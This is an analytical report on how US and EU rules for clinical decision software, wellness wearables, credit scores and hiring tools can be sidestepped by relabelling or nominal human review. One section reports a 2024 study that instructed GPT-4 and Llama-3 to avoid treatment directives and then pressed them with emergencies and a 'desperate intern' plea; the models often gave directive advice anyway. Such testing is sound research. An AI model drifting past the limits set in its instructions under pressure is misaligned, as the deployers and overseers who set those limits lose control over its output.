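| Change to the software | FDA's position | Does the risk to the patient change? |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Device under FDA oversight | Yes, the doctor has less time to check and an error can do harm sooner |
| It adds genetic variants of no established relevance | Device under FDA oversight | Probably, because the doctor cannot judge what they add |
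| It advises the patient directly | Device, though other FDA policies may spare it enforcement | Yes, no professional considers the advice first |

The 24-hour rule reflects a real difference in risk, but the FDA does not say where "future" begins. It also will not review another of its examples, software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear which predictions between a day and the distant future would need review.

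A maker could exploit that uncertainty. Suppose it has a model that is good at predicting which patients will have a heart attack tomorrow, and sells it as a predictor of 30-day risk. Those patients would still have high scores, since the 30 days include tomorrow, and a doctor who saw a score of 60% would probably act the same afternoon. Changing the stated period would therefore change very little about how doctors use the score. Regulators could detect this by checking when doctors act on the score and whether the maker had tested it over 30 days.

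The rule on genetic data also has a sound basis, since an input of unproven relevance can distort the score. But the rule covers only which inputs the software uses, not how it combines them. Software can combine four respected inputs badly, for instance by treating a man who gave up smoking 20 years ago as if he still smoked, and the doctor would see only familiar items on the screen. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies, but nobody at the agency checks those studies before the software is sold.

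Sometimes a change that looks like relabelling reflects earlier review. Software that recommends cancer drugs after reading a file of genetic variants is a device, but it can be exempt if a doctor instead types in the result of an FDA-authorised mutation test. The advice might be identical, but the FDA has already reviewed the mutation test. For the same reason, software may summarise a radiologist's findings and suggest a diagnosis without review, but it needs review to analyse the scan itself.

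### Wellness products and the claims made for a reading

The Cures Act has a separate exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. On 6 January the FDA also revised its guidance on these wellness products. Whether a product qualifies for the exclusion depends largely on what its maker claims about it.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure. The FDA wrote that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the company ties it to wellness. WHOOP publicly disagreed, describing the feature as a wellness product designed to help people understand how their bodies respond to daily life. Six months later, the agency largely abandoned its position. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support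 Software and Wearable Products* (2026) describes an example in the new guidance that closely resembles WHOOP's product. The example is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery. It counts as a wellness product as long as the maker has validated the blood pressure values and does not intend medical use.

A disclaimer is not enough, because the product must also be non-invasive, must not stand in for an authorised device and must not prompt specific medical action. Another example is a product that measures haemoglobin, lactate and electrolyte balance in elite athletes. Its label limits it to exercise and fitness, although doctors use haemoglobin to diagnose anaemia.

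Suppose two watches with the same sensor both show 152 over 96. One maker says its watch helps detect high blood pressure, and the other says its watch tracks recovery after exercise. Only the first watch is a medical device. The two cases meet three of the conditions for regulatory arbitrage, because the judgment is the same, the review differs and each maker chooses its own claims. Whether the effect is also much the same depends on what the wearer knows. Someone who knows that 152 is high may stop worrying, or call a doctor, whichever watch he owns. Someone who doesn't know may ignore the number on the second watch but heed the warning on the first.

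The FDA's limits on notifications could make that second person worse off. A wellness product may suggest that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but according to Gonzalez and Newberger it may not call the reading abnormal or use clinical thresholds. To remain a wellness product, it must therefore leave out the information that would make an accurate reading useful. Gonzalez and Newberger predict that advice to see a doctor will confuse people if it comes without a reason. They also find it hard to reconcile the ban on clinical thresholds with the permission to show validated clinical values.

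The old approach was not obviously better. Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors, while smaller companies that asked the FDA about similar products were sometimes told that these were medical devices. A clear rule treats companies more equally. The requirement to validate clinical values also gives wearers some protection, although the FDA does not examine the evidence before sale.

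### Chatbots without a fixed form

The rules for advice assume that a maker can say in advance what its software will do, but a large language model can list treatment options in one answer and order a specific injection in the next. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 within the limits for software that is not a medical device. Those versions are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

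The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation. It was to support a professional's judgment, and to avoid specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked for preventive advice about a patient, followed by help with an emergency. The five emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke and an opioid overdose. Finally, the user claimed to be an intern who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. Weissman and colleagues reported these shares of device-like answers in their 2024 preprint:

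| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive advice (final answers) | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from a "desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

Both models gave fewer device-like answers to the intern's plea than to the plain emergency request, although the plea was designed to break down their compliance. Llama-3 also began device-like answers to four of the preventive questions, then replaced each with a refusal.

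The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld useful advice about a person who might be dying, so a high figure doesn't measure harm. The experiment shows that written limits on a model's output did little to control it. This is a problem for a system that depends on intended use, because a maker could sincerely intend its product to give general information while the product told a nurse which drug to give. Newer models may follow such instructions much better, or may give specific advice more readily, and the 2024 figures aren't enough to tell which.

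Even a model that shows its reasoning may not satisfy the fourth criterion. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that a language model's explanation is just more output, and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Xu adds that a citation may be real but fail to support the claim, and that a confident sentence can hide considerable uncertainty. The first objection seems to read the law too strictly, because a doctor who can confirm a recommended dose in the drug's official labelling has reviewed its basis, however the model arrived at it. The problem with citations is more serious, because a doctor who has to open every source may be slower with the software than without it.

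By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reports. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies were concentrating on administrative tools and on following established guidelines until the FDA explained what it would require. This is evidence that the boundary of FDA regulation affects what companies build. But a company that limits itself to appointment letters because the rules for diagnosis are unclear has also chosen a less dangerous activity, so the evidence doesn't show that companies are disguising risky products.

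In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on a different way to assess generative AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the approach would consider how independently a function acts and how much harm an incorrect output could cause. A heart risk score that leaves the next step to the user would rank low on independence, and software that sends a patient to the emergency department would rank higher. The FDA recognises that there may be no sharp line between the two, and that a chatbot can become more directive as a conversation continues.

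This comes closer to tracking the effect of advice than a rule about lists and single answers does. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices. A product outside the definition of a device would never undergo the new risk assessment. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is also only an early-stage discussion paper, and it drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

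### NarxCare's opioid risk score

NarxCare, made by the American company Bamboo Health, scores patients' risk of an opioid overdose. More than 20 states have built it into their prescription monitoring programmes, the databases in which clinicians can look up a patient's history of controlled drugs. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of reports of patients who could not get pain treatment because of their scores. These reports cannot show how often this happens, or what the same doctors would have done if they had seen the prescription history without the score.

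Bamboo Health published technical documentation in 2023 describing a fairly simple statistical model, logistic regression, with inputs including opioid doses and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from this description, using California's prescription records and a national set of insurance claims. They also tried more complex models and added information about patients' neighbourhoods.

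The company reports a precision of 0.75 for NarxCare, which means that 75 of every 100 patients it flags have the outcome it predicts. In the reconstructions, between 1 and 32 of every 100 did.

The comparison has serious limits, which the researchers acknowledge. The company trained its model on more than 5,000 overdose deaths and 500,000 other patients in a Midwestern state. The California records contained no diagnoses or causes of death, so the reconstruction there predicted who would receive medication for opioid addiction. With the insurance data, it predicted diagnoses of opioid-related harm. A model can be good at predicting deaths and poor at predicting these other outcomes. The gap might also come from inputs or data processing that the company did not disclose, or from a flaw in how it built its own test. The study shows that the published description was not enough for outsiders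 to check the company's figures. It can't show that NarxCare's scores are wrong, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they are.

NarxCare's legal position is also disputed. Wang and colleagues write that it falls outside the current definition of software as a medical device and so avoids review before sale. They argue that it should count as a device, partly because FDA guidance says risk scores fail the third criterion. But the FDA had deleted that statement the month before their article appeared. The stronger argument now relies on the fourth criterion, which is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the score.

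Suppose a patient's score is high because she has had five prescribers in two years. Her doctor may know that all five work at the same clinic and cover for one another, so he can reasonably discount the score. But first he has to know that the number of prescribers affected it, and preferably by how much. He could not learn this from a general description of the model. A pharmacist who has never met the patient would find it even harder to decide whether to discount the score, although the FDA counts both as health care professionals.

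The NarxCare score appears in a state database, where it looks like a record, but a clinician may treat it as advice about whether to prescribe. This widely used score can influence treatment even though no one outside the company has been able to confirm how well it works. That concern is better supported than a charge of regulatory arbitrage, which the score's two forms do not establish. Wang and colleagues mention reports that some developers design tools to stay below regulatory thresholds, but they do not accuse Bamboo Health of doing so.

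### The case for the exemption

Much of the software that the Cures Act exempts is mundane and useful. The FDA's examples include programs that warn of drug interactions, remind doctors about cancer screening and flag low potassium in patients about to take digoxin, a heart drug that can be dangerous when potassium is low. Medical textbooks contain the same advice, and the FDA doesn't review them. If every change to such a program needed permission, a hospital might spend months using an outdated guideline. The professional who receives the advice can also lose their licence or be sued for a careless decision.

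The fourth criterion gives makers a reason to be open. The company with the depression program could leave the device category by showing doctors its studies and matching those studies to the patient. Regulators should want this change of channel because it gives doctors a better chance of catching mistakes. If regulators reviewed all medical advice equally, makers would lose this incentive to be open.

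Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote and held back useful products. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it issued the 2026 guidance, wanted the agency to get out of the way of tools that doctors find useful, the National Law Review reports. Usefulness to doctors is a weaker argument than the others, because a doctor can tell whether a program saves her time but might need hundreds of patients and several years to learn whether its figure of 18% is accurate.

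The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but delay does harm patients if the software works. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

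The exemption is therefore most convincing when software applies a published guideline and the doctor has time to read it, and least convincing for a statistical score, because she cannot tell from the inputs whether the model weighs them correctly. The FDA also learns less about failures of exempt software, because its makers do not have to report injuries and malfunctions as device makers do. Hospitals can fill some of the gap. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely, though it is often unclear who should make sure that performance does not decline.

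Some of those centres also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for these models, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The framework would regulate them, but not as commercial devices.

### Europe's Rule 11

European law gives makers much less reason to turn a directive into a suggestion. Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides "information which is used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is at least Class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is in Class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

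Software stays under this rule even if a doctor can review the basis for its advice. The heart risk score would be in Class IIa or higher whether it predicted risk over the next ten years or the next day, and whether it gave one recommendation or five. The EU and US also differ on simpler products. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's highest court held, under the previous device law, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that are not devices.

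The higher class can bring further duties under the AI Act. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that an AI system can count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A European maker may therefore have to meet two sets of rules to sell advice that an American competitor could sell without prior review.

Rule 11 may therefore cover too much software. A program that applies a published formula to three numbers can need an outside assessment even if every doctor could do the sum by hand, and explaining the program well does not reduce its maker's obligations. The rule applies only to software that is a medical device, which depends on the purpose its maker gives it. Khan and Saeed note that the same general-purpose model may be subject only to transparency duties when a hospital uses it for administration, but become regulated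 device software when it gives advice about a particular patient. A European maker could therefore gain much more by calling a clinical tool administrative than by calling an instruction a suggestion.

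## Decisions: how much influence a score must have before decision rules apply

Rule 11 covers medical software that informs a decision, however little weight the doctor gives it. Laws on lending and hiring usually apply only when a score has more influence than that on what happens to a person, and they define the required amount in different ways. A lender that uses the same model and cut-off in every branch could therefore have duties in one place that it doesn't have in another, depending on how its loan officers use the 12% estimate.

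### From "solely automated" to "assist"

Among the common wordings, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the highest threshold, applying only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". California's rules cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. New York City's hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making, and the "principal basis" test for US federal agencies requires a similar degree of influence.

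Colorado's new law applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision. The state's regulators have considered reading that phrase to cover either an output that is a "substantial factor" in the decision or any output with more than a trivial impact. The law's definition of the technology is wider than both readings and includes anything used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. Canada's directive on federal automated decisions also covers systems that only assist an official.

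All of these wordings apply if the software refuses the applicant automatically. The table compares two situations in which a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies the wording of New York's law to loans, although that law covers only jobs.

| Wording | Officer confirms the refusal after four seconds | Officer studies the file and gives the 12% limited weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated (GDPR) | Probably applies | Does not apply, unless the score came from outside |
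| "Substantially replace" (California) | Applies | Does not apply |
| "Substantially assist or replace" (New York City) | Applies | Applies only if the 12% outweighs every other criterion or overrules the officer |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, current draft rules) | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| More than trivial (Colorado, the other reading) | Applies | Applies |
| "Make, guide, or assist" (Colorado's definition of the technology) | Applies | Applies |

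The GDPR entry in the middle column is only "probably" because the regulation doesn't define human involvement, although European data protection authorities treat a token human step as no involvement. Under that reading, an officer's quick click does little to get a lender lighter review, but it may help more in practice because someone would have to discover that the officer took only four seconds.

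### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audits compare results by sex and race.

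The phrase "substantially assist or replace" could have covered a lot of software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limited it to cases where an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The second situation is easy to avoid. Suppose loan officers mark applications out of 100, with up to 40 points for the model's estimate, 30 for income and 30 for existing debts. The estimate carries the most weight, so the New York wording would apply. The lender then merges income and debts into one criterion called "affordability", worth 60 points. The wording no longer applies because the estimate now carries less weight than affordability, but every applicant gets the same total as before. This would meet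 all four conditions for regulatory arbitrage and cost less than hiring someone to enter the rejections.

Employers also fall outside the law if they ensure that human managers play the predominant role in decisions, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. The firm describes proposed state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

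Few employers have visibly complied. Soon after the law took effect in July 2023, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies that had published audits (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

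Employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered may also distort the published results. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a figure below 0.8 is often a warning sign in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair on this measure, but an employer whose tool scored 0.6 would have had a strong reason to decide that its managers played the predominant role and that it was therefore not covered.

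City officials did little to settle such questions. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit criticised the city's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. Nobody had ruled on these cases, and some may have depended on whether a tool met the definition.

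The city has since promised improvements. Its record so far shows that a threshold is very hard to check when employers apply it to themselves and don't have to publish their reasoning. The record provides less evidence of whether the wording was too narrow, because weak enforcement would have undermined a wider law too.

### California's test of the human reviewer

California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Covered businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it processed their information, and usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

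These duties depend on what the human reviewer does. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that technology "substantially replaces" a human decision if a business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the output and how to use it, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently.

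The officer who clicks after four seconds fails this test because she has analysed nothing. Suppose the lender trains its officers and gives them 15 minutes for each of the 300 applications a year that the software recommends refusing, or 75 hours in total. If the officers really study the files, the lender no longer has to give notice or offer appeals under these rules, even if it still refuses 297 of the 300 applicants.

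That result is easier to defend than the trick with the points. In 15 minutes an officer might notice a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, the kind of error an appeal is meant to catch. But the test depends on the officer's procedure, so it cannot distinguish officers who agree with a good model from officers who have learned that disagreeing with it causes trouble. To tell them apart, regulators would need evidence about reliance, meaning how far the output changes people's decisions.

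The rules also cover only the "provision or denial" of a service. If the 12% estimate leads the officer to approve the loan at a higher interest rate, the applicant has still received the service, so the rules seem not to apply. They also generally don't apply to small businesses. Much ordinary bank lending is exempt as well, because California's privacy statute excludes data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

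### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's first law on AI decisions, a 2024 act covering "high-risk" AI systems, never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

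Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a lender to tell applicants that it uses AI in decisions about them. If an AI output materially influences a refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the output's role in plain language. It must also explain how the applicant can find out which system the lender used and where the data came from. A lender can include all this in the notices that federal credit law already requires, so this may add little paperwork.

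The applicant can then ask for a "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The applicant can also correct factual errors in her data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, but the law doesn't require the lender to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If her data is accurate but the model's output is wrong, her only remedy under this law is the human review.

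She can't sue under the law, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The attorney general's office is also writing the rules that will determine how much influence a score must have for the law to apply.

#### Two readings of "materially influence"

Under the statute, an AI output materially influences a decision if it is more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter) and it affects the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two ways to apply this test.

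Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An estimate that counted for a fifth of the officer's decision would not be de minimis, even if income counted for far more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis unless it is a "substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if independent information "played a significantly larger role", so the same estimate could fall outside the law. Standard 2 seems to depart further from the usual meaning of "de minimis", because few people would call a fifth of a decision too small to matter. It also reuses a phrase from the repealed 2024 act, which covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision.

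Under both versions, the law assumed that a score or recommendation was a material influence if it concerned the applicant, the officer saw it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The lender could overcome this assumption by proving otherwise. An output that screened what the officer saw could also count as a material influence.

Under Standard 1, the lender could rebut the presumption by showing that the officer had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the estimate, had never looked at it, or had decided against it. Under Standard 2, the lender could rebut the presumption by showing that the officer had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide.

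The evidence for Standard 1 is more useful for judging the score's effect. If the record shows that an officer wrote "approve", saw the 12% and then refused, the score probably changed the outcome, but it probably didn't if she had already written "refuse". The evidence for Standard 2 is mostly about her working conditions and closely resembles California's test. An officer could have the bank statements, the skill and the authority, and still refuse only because of the 12%.

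The department adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomed that choice but wants the department to drop the part of the presumption based on consistent outcomes. Crenshaw argues that this part "conflates correlation with causation", because it applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, and that it removes the incentive to have a person review cases at all.

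The first objection is logically correct. Suppose officers who saw only the bank statements would have refused 240 of the 297 applicants anyway. The estimate then changed 57 outcomes, but the presumption applies to all 297. An accurate model's estimates would also often match good officers' judgments, so a more accurate model would trigger the presumption more often.

But neither the applicant nor the attorney general can tell which 57 refusals the estimate caused, and only the lender could have collected the evidence. Without a presumption, Colorado could end up like New York, with lenders quietly deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. The worry about incentives also seems overstated, since the draft lets a lender rebut the presumption by showing real human review. Crenshaw acknowledges that the draft accepts independent review of substantial information, consistently applied cut-offs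 and other evidence from the time of the decision.

Crenshaw also asks the department to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds. This exclusion is reasonable for a rule that borrowers must earn at least $20,000, but much less so for the lender's 10% cut-off, which applies a fixed rule to a model's prediction. If the exclusion covered both, the lender could attribute its refusals to a simple threshold.

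The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which advocates for children, urged the department to adopt stronger rules instead. An EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

#### Exclusions from the Colorado law

However the final rules define influence, the statute excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. An AI summary of the applicant's bank statements seems to fit this exclusion, and according to the department's notice, the output of such tools cannot count as a material influence. If the summary leaves out her second income and the officer refuses her because of that omission, the law would probably not apply, even though the summary could have changed the outcome more than a score of 12%.

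Lawmakers had a reason for the exclusion, since a lender should not have to send legal notices just because an officer used software to translate a payslip. Much will depend on the word "solely". Another part of the statute excludes summarising only if the system produces no score, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The applicant could argue that "income appears irregular" is an inference. It would be harder to argue that an omission is an inference, because nothing on the page looks like one.

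Colorado's law also exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so a bank's points-based spreadsheet could fall outside both that law and the federal guidance on bank models. The law's definition of a consequential decision excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, so an AI system that marks a benefit claim as suspicious might not be covered, even if the agency then stops the payments.

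General-purpose chatbots are also exempt, but only if their usage policy prohibits use in consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for that purpose. A lender that sets up a chatbot to assess applicants would seem to lose the exemption, even if the policy prohibits that use.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The American laws mostly apply to the person who uses a score, but in December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a case about a company that produces scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will meet their payment obligations and sends the result to banks and other businesses. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she believed was wrong.

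SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the EU court to interpret Article 22.

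Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The SCHUFA case depended mainly on the first condition. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says the term may include a "measure". The judges concluded that the term was broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.

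The second condition was then easily met, because SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Treating the score itself as the decision is the most important step in the ruling, because a bank then can't make the decision less automated by having an officer read the score afterwards.

The officer's behaviour matters only to the third condition, that the score affects the person significantly. A score does so if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the judges held that this condition was met as well.

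#### The gap in protection

The judges had a practical reason for reading "decision" so broadly. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the score, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could perhaps demand an explanation from the bank, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and warned that it would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

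The Zabriskies faced much the same gap in legal protection in the United States, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling left them with nobody to sue. The majority in that case considered how Fannie Mae intended its findings to be used, whereas the European judges looked at what banks did with SCHUFA's score, so SCHUFA's description of its own role could not decide the case.

The ruling has serious consequences for scoring firms because Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the firm, that a law with suitable safeguards authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A credit agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it would need their consent or a suitable law. The German court doubted that Germany's existing law qualified, because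 it regulated how businesses use scores and not how agencies create them.

The ruling gives less guidance on a lender that calculates the 12% itself. That lender knows how its model works and also decides on the loan, so the applicant has one company to ask and there is no gap. The broad meaning of "decision" might still cover the lender's estimate. But if a court applied the ruling only to outside scores, the lender could reduce its duties by bringing the model in-house, as it can under American credit-reporting law.

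#### Why a scoring firm wants banks to deny reliance

After SCHUFA, the legal status of a score depends on how the recipient uses it. Suppose an agency sends the same 12% estimate to two banks. Bank A refuses 97 of every 100 people with that score, while Bank B refuses 40 and relies mainly on income. The estimate counts as a decision when the agency sends it to Bank A, but probably not when it sends it to Bank B.

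The agency therefore has a reason to ask Bank A to state, perhaps in their contract, that the score is only one of several factors. Such a statement is very easy to make. If courts accepted it, the agency would no longer need to satisfy Article 22, and Bank A could still refuse 97 people in 100. This would be a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, because the judgment, the effect and the parties would stay the same.

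Courts have good grounds to reject a statement like that. The EU court relied on a finding about how banks respond to poor scores, and a contract clause cannot change that finding. But evidence of how a bank responds is hard to get. An applicant knows about one refusal, and the agency may know only which scores it sent. Bank A knows how many people it refused at each score, but it has little reason to publish figures that would create legal trouble for its supplier.

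Some banks will be telling the truth when they say they don't rely heavily on the score. If the ruling led Bank A to examine incomes and approve 50 of the 97 people it used to refuse, the agency's score would have much less influence on the bank's decisions, and lighter review of the score would be proportionate. Regulators would need figures on outcomes, because the contract might be worded the same way whether or not a bank relies heavily on the score.

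#### Later cases

The EU court returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm's automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that without the missed payment her risk would have been 7%.

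The court also limited the use of trade secrecy, which SCHUFA had cited against OQ. A firm that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

National authorities have also applied Article 22. An Austrian decision in 2025 applied the test to KSV1870, another credit agency. In the same year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused credit card applications from several people with good credit and did not properly explain why when they asked. The Hamburg case was easier in one respect, because software made the refusals and nobody had to work out how strongly an officer relied on a score. Cases in which bank staff weigh a score against other evidence will be harder, and "draws strongly"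 does not specify a percentage for courts to apply.

### The AI Act's exemptions for minor tasks

The GDPR protects the person whom a decision affects. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that make and use the system, and it starts from a list of high-risk uses that includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do one of four kinds of task:

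- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned bank statements into a table.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of an officer's finished decision letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as one branch refusing far more people than the others. It must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
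- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating the documents in a loan file.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things about a person, such as her economic situation, health or reliability. The 12% estimate is profiling, so the lender's model is high-risk under this part of the Act whether an officer ignores the estimate, weighs it or follows it every time. Adding a confirmation click does not change that classification.

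An AI summary of the bank statements is harder to classify. If it only lists the payments in order, it may count as preparation. If it describes the applicant as financially unreliable, it evaluates her and is probably profiling. Colorado's exclusion for summaries has a similar boundary, but the EU's is stricter in one way, because profiling removes the exemption even if the output has little influence on the decision.

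#### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment on 19 May 2026, would make the rules even harder to avoid. The draft is not binding, and final guidelines would not be either, because only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification, and providers would assess components together if they jointly shape a decision. If a company sold one module that summarises bank statements and another that uses the summaries to score applicants' risk, it could not treat the first as a harmless preparatory tool. This would close a gap in the American guidance on bank models.

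Much still depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states. Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses. Forbidding credit decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales examples show a bank assessing borrowers.

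A customer can also change a system's purpose. If a lender's branches start using a bought-in loss forecast to decide on individual applicants, the lender may take on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act, because it has made the system high-risk. This approach tracks the effect of the output more closely than a rule based only on the original label, although an authority would first have to learn what the branches were doing.

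#### Documents, registration and dates

European providers classify their own systems, as employers in New York do, but they must keep a record. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption to document its assessment before it sells the system and to show it to the authorities on request. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. A researcher who found an entry for a hiring tool could question the provider's reasoning, though a missing entry would not show whether the provider had broken the law. New York's law gave the investigators in *Null Compliance* no comparable record to examine.

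The 2026 amendment delayed these rules. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

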